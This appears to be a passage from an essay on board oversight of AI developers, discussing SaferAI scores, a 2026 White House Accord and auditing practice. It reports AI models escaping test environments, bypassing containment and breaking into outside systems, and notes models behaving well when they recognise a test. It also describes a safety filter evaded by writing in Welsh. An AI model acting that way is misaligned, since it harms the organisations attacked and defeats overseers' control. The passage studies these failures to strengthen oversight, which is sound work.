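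Naver's result also shows that a risk committee doesn't guarantee informed decisions. Naver scored 90% because its board, or the board's risk committee, makes the final decision on risks. But it scored only 10% for the reports that managers send upwards, so its directors may know very little about the risks they decide on.

The study measured only what companies had promised in public, so a developer's actual practice could be better or worse than its score. The criteria also set a very high standard, taken from industries with decades of practice. SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. None of this affects the simplest findings, such as that seven companies did not mention internal audit.

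### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia promised to adopt much of what Schuett had proposed. They made the promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump after a run of incidents in which AI models had broken into outside systems.

The Accord's name is misleading. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and on the same day ordered federal agencies to use his preferred term. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, point out that in the Accord the term means AI in general. A director who had learned the term from Bostrom would expect a document about machines that exceed human ability in almost every field, but the Accord applies to the frontier models that companies are already training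 and selling.

The document takes up one page, with another for signatures, and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises them:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and they should keep models from breaking into systems in ways nobody intended.
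2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this. It receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and it makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

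Suppose a developer has a model that can write software for attacking power stations. Safety engineers add a filter to block requests for such software. An internal team tries to get around the filter and finds that it fails when a user writes in Welsh. The engineers repair it, and an outside evaluator repeats the test in 50 languages. The board's committee reads the reports from all three groups and asks why nobody had tested the filter in Welsh earlier.

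### How the layers fit the three lines model

The Accord's layers resemble the three lines model, but they don't match it one for one.

| Layer of the Accord | Place in the three lines model | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | First line: the people who build and run the model | Who owns each risk |
| Internal checking team | Third line if it answers to the board, second line if it answers to managers | Whom the team answers to |
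| Outside auditor or evaluator | Outside the three lines, as an extra check | Who chooses the auditor, and what the auditor may see |
| Independent board committee | The board, which all three lines serve | Whether it can stop a release |

The second row matters most. In the three lines model, internal auditors are valuable because they do not depend on the managers whose work they check. The fourth layer mentions "internal auditors", which suggests that the Accord's checking team is meant to be independent. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, read the second layer differently, as a dedicated team that manages the safety controls. If that team also checked the controls, it would be checking its own work.

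As Mascellino describes them, none of the four layers includes a risk officer whose job is to tell the chief executive that a model is too dangerous to release. The people in these layers check whether the controls work as intended, but not whether the remaining danger is acceptable. A control that works as intended might stop 99% of attempts to get help with a pathogen. Someone still has to estimate how often people will try, and decide whether the other 1% is a reason to hold the model back.

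Even so, most of the signatories would have to change a good deal. The table shows how SaferAI researchers scored them in 2025 on the matters the Accord covers, and on challenge to management, which it does not cover.

| Company | People who can challenge management | Internal audit | Oversight by the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 0% | 90% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 10% | 10% or less |
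| Meta | 25% | 0% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 10% or less | 10% | 10% or less |
| Nvidia | 50% | 0% | 10% or less |

OpenAI was the only one of the six that clearly had the board committee already, and it had promised nothing about internal audit. The other five have to create a committee or show that an existing one fills the role. An ordinary audit committee could do so, but its members would need to understand model testing as well as accounts.

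The Accord also lists "alignment", in the safety researchers' sense, among the things to monitor in a model, alongside chemical weapons and hacking. Directors of six very large companies now have a document, signed by their own managers, that makes misalignment part of a board committee's work.

### A promise without a penalty

The Accord is voluntary, so a company that signed and then did nothing would be breaking its promise without violating any new law. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and they accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

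In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues that the pact is too weak because companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The objection is strong because each layer contains a word the company can interpret for itself. One developer might call an auditor independent even if the auditor earns half their income from that developer. Another might let the auditor see the written procedures but not the model.

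The second possibility is realistic. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only to check whether staff had followed the procedures, not whether the procedures kept anyone safe. That would not meet the Accord's third layer, which is about whether the controls work.

In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune article, Avani Desai (2026) wrote about a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, an accredited firm that sells audits of AI systems and would gain from a rule that only accredited auditors count, but the question is a good one. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created a public body in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies, and made board audit committees responsible for hiring and paying those auditors. No such body inspects AI auditors, and a chief executive can choose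 the friendliest one.

The signatories defended the Accord mainly as a beginning. Zuckerberg said it was meant to give customers and the public confidence that the technology works as the companies intend, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). He said it was something the whole industry could agree on, though not the only thing the companies would ever do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, sounded more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

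The best argument for the proposal is that the whole industry would agree to it. A developer that pays for audits and waits for the results loses time to rivals that do neither, but if all six developers wait, none falls behind. This works only if each can check that the others are keeping the promise, which they can't do if the committees and their reports are private. Each company could solve this fairly easily by publishing its committee's members, the auditor's name and the number of unresolved problems.

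The promise may also be enforceable to some extent without a new law, because a listed company that told investors it had an independent safety committee when it didn't could be sued for misleading them. Trump has meanwhile told reporters that he might form a 10-person group on AI safety, according to Deutscher. Such a group might be useful, but it could not replace a board committee, which can instruct the chief executive.

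### EY's version for other boards

The Accord soon reached companies that had not signed it. On 1 October, two days after the signing, EY published *From Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligence* (Depa, Vanvaria and colleagues, 2026), which offers to show "enterprises" how to build trust in AI through governance, controls, independent assurance and board oversight. In early November, EY published an article for directors, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026).

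EY kept the outline of the Accord in its October article, whose list of controls, independent assurance and board oversight closely follows the four layers. This is reasonable, since any company with AI agents can use people who run the controls, people who check them and directors who read the results. A bank, for example, could usefully follow the Accord by asking an outsider to test whether its payment agent stops on command.

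The purpose changed, however. The signatories promised to monitor the capabilities and alignment of the models they train. EY presents the November article as advice on how boards can "strengthen AI governance through more active oversight", which could describe almost any guide for directors since 2020. A retailer has no frontier model to monitor during training, so a version for retailers has to drop that part or turn it into something else, which leaves general AI governance.

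EY has a commercial interest here, because the Accord's third layer creates demand for assurance, the service of checking a company's claims for a fee. EY placed the November article among its pages on assurance, and three of the article's four named authors also worked on the October article. If boards not covered by the Accord conclude that they need an outside AI auditor too, EY will have many more potential clients than the six signatories.

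This followed the same path as responsible AI some years earlier, but faster. A concern about dangerous models became a set of procedures, and a firm that sells those procedures brought them to everyone else. Ordinary companies may well have benefited. But a director who encountered the Accord only in this form could easily take it for a standard of good management and miss that it was created because AI models had broken into other organisations' computers.

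If a retailer's AI supplier is one of the six, the retailer's board could instead use the original Accord to ask the supplier who its outside auditor is and whether its board committee has met. The supplier might refuse to answer, but refusing would become awkward if a few hundred large customers asked.

### When managers control the evidence

Most of what a board committee reads comes from people who work for the chief executive. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) describes limited time and information as the basic constraint on all boards. The constraint is tighter for an AI developer's board because the subject is harder and the reports may be out of date within weeks.

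Controls that AI developers had placed on their models failed in several incidents in 2026, which shows why board oversight matters. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also reported models that had got out of their test environments. In August, OpenAI disclosed that the model behind a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had bypassed the mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

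A committee that read a report listing the company's controls would have had no warning of any of this. OpenAI had the mechanism, someone was responsible for it, and it would have appeared in the correct column of a risk register. Directors would have needed to know whether anyone had let a capable model try to get past it, and what had happened.

On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu recounts. OpenAI had the highest-scoring board committee of any signatory. The committee's power to stop a release was of little use at the time if it never heard those warnings, and its directors have harder questions to answer if it did.

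Warnings can fail to reach a board even when nobody lies. Suppose a researcher's concern has to pass through four managers, and each forwards 80% of the concerns they receive and sensibly drops the rest as minor. About 41% of concerns (0.8⁴) would then reach the board. The managers will probably forward the most alarming ones, but they'll judge what is alarming by past failures.

A committee can do quite a lot about this, and most of it needs no new law.

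| How the evidence can fail | What the committee can do |
|---|---|
| Managers leave a warning out of the board's papers | Meet safety staff regularly without their managers |
| Managers choose which tests to report | Have an auditor pick test records at random |
| Managers tone down an outside evaluator's report | Hire the evaluator itself and receive the report first |
| News of an incident arrives late | Set a deadline in hours, and record who knew what and when |
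| The model behaves well because it recognises a test | Compare the tests with records of what the model does in real use |

The third item, a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, would be new for the industry. None of the 12 companies in SaferAI's study had made this promise, and all 12 scored 0% on that point. A committee could quickly add it to the evaluator's contract.

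Random checks find common faults more reliably than rare ones. If a model misbehaves in 5% of its test runs, an auditor who examines 60 runs chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one example (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If it misbehaves in one run out of a thousand, the chance falls to 6%, and the auditor would have to examine about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. People can't read that many long records closely, so the auditor would need software to search them.

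Directors could also use AI to read more of the evidence themselves. Jørgensen expects AI to make boards less dependent on what executives show them, although nearly half of public companies have not yet formally allowed it in board work. Directors of an AI developer would do better to use a competitor's model than their own company's, because a misaligned model would be unreliable for assessing reports about itself.

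The last difficulty is timing. A committee that receives a worrying report the evening before a release is under great pressure to let the release go ahead, because the launch is booked, customers are waiting and a rival may release something the same week. The committee is in a much stronger position if it told managers in writing, months earlier, which test results would stop a release. Managers would then have to persuade the directors to break their own rule, and the minutes would show that they had asked.
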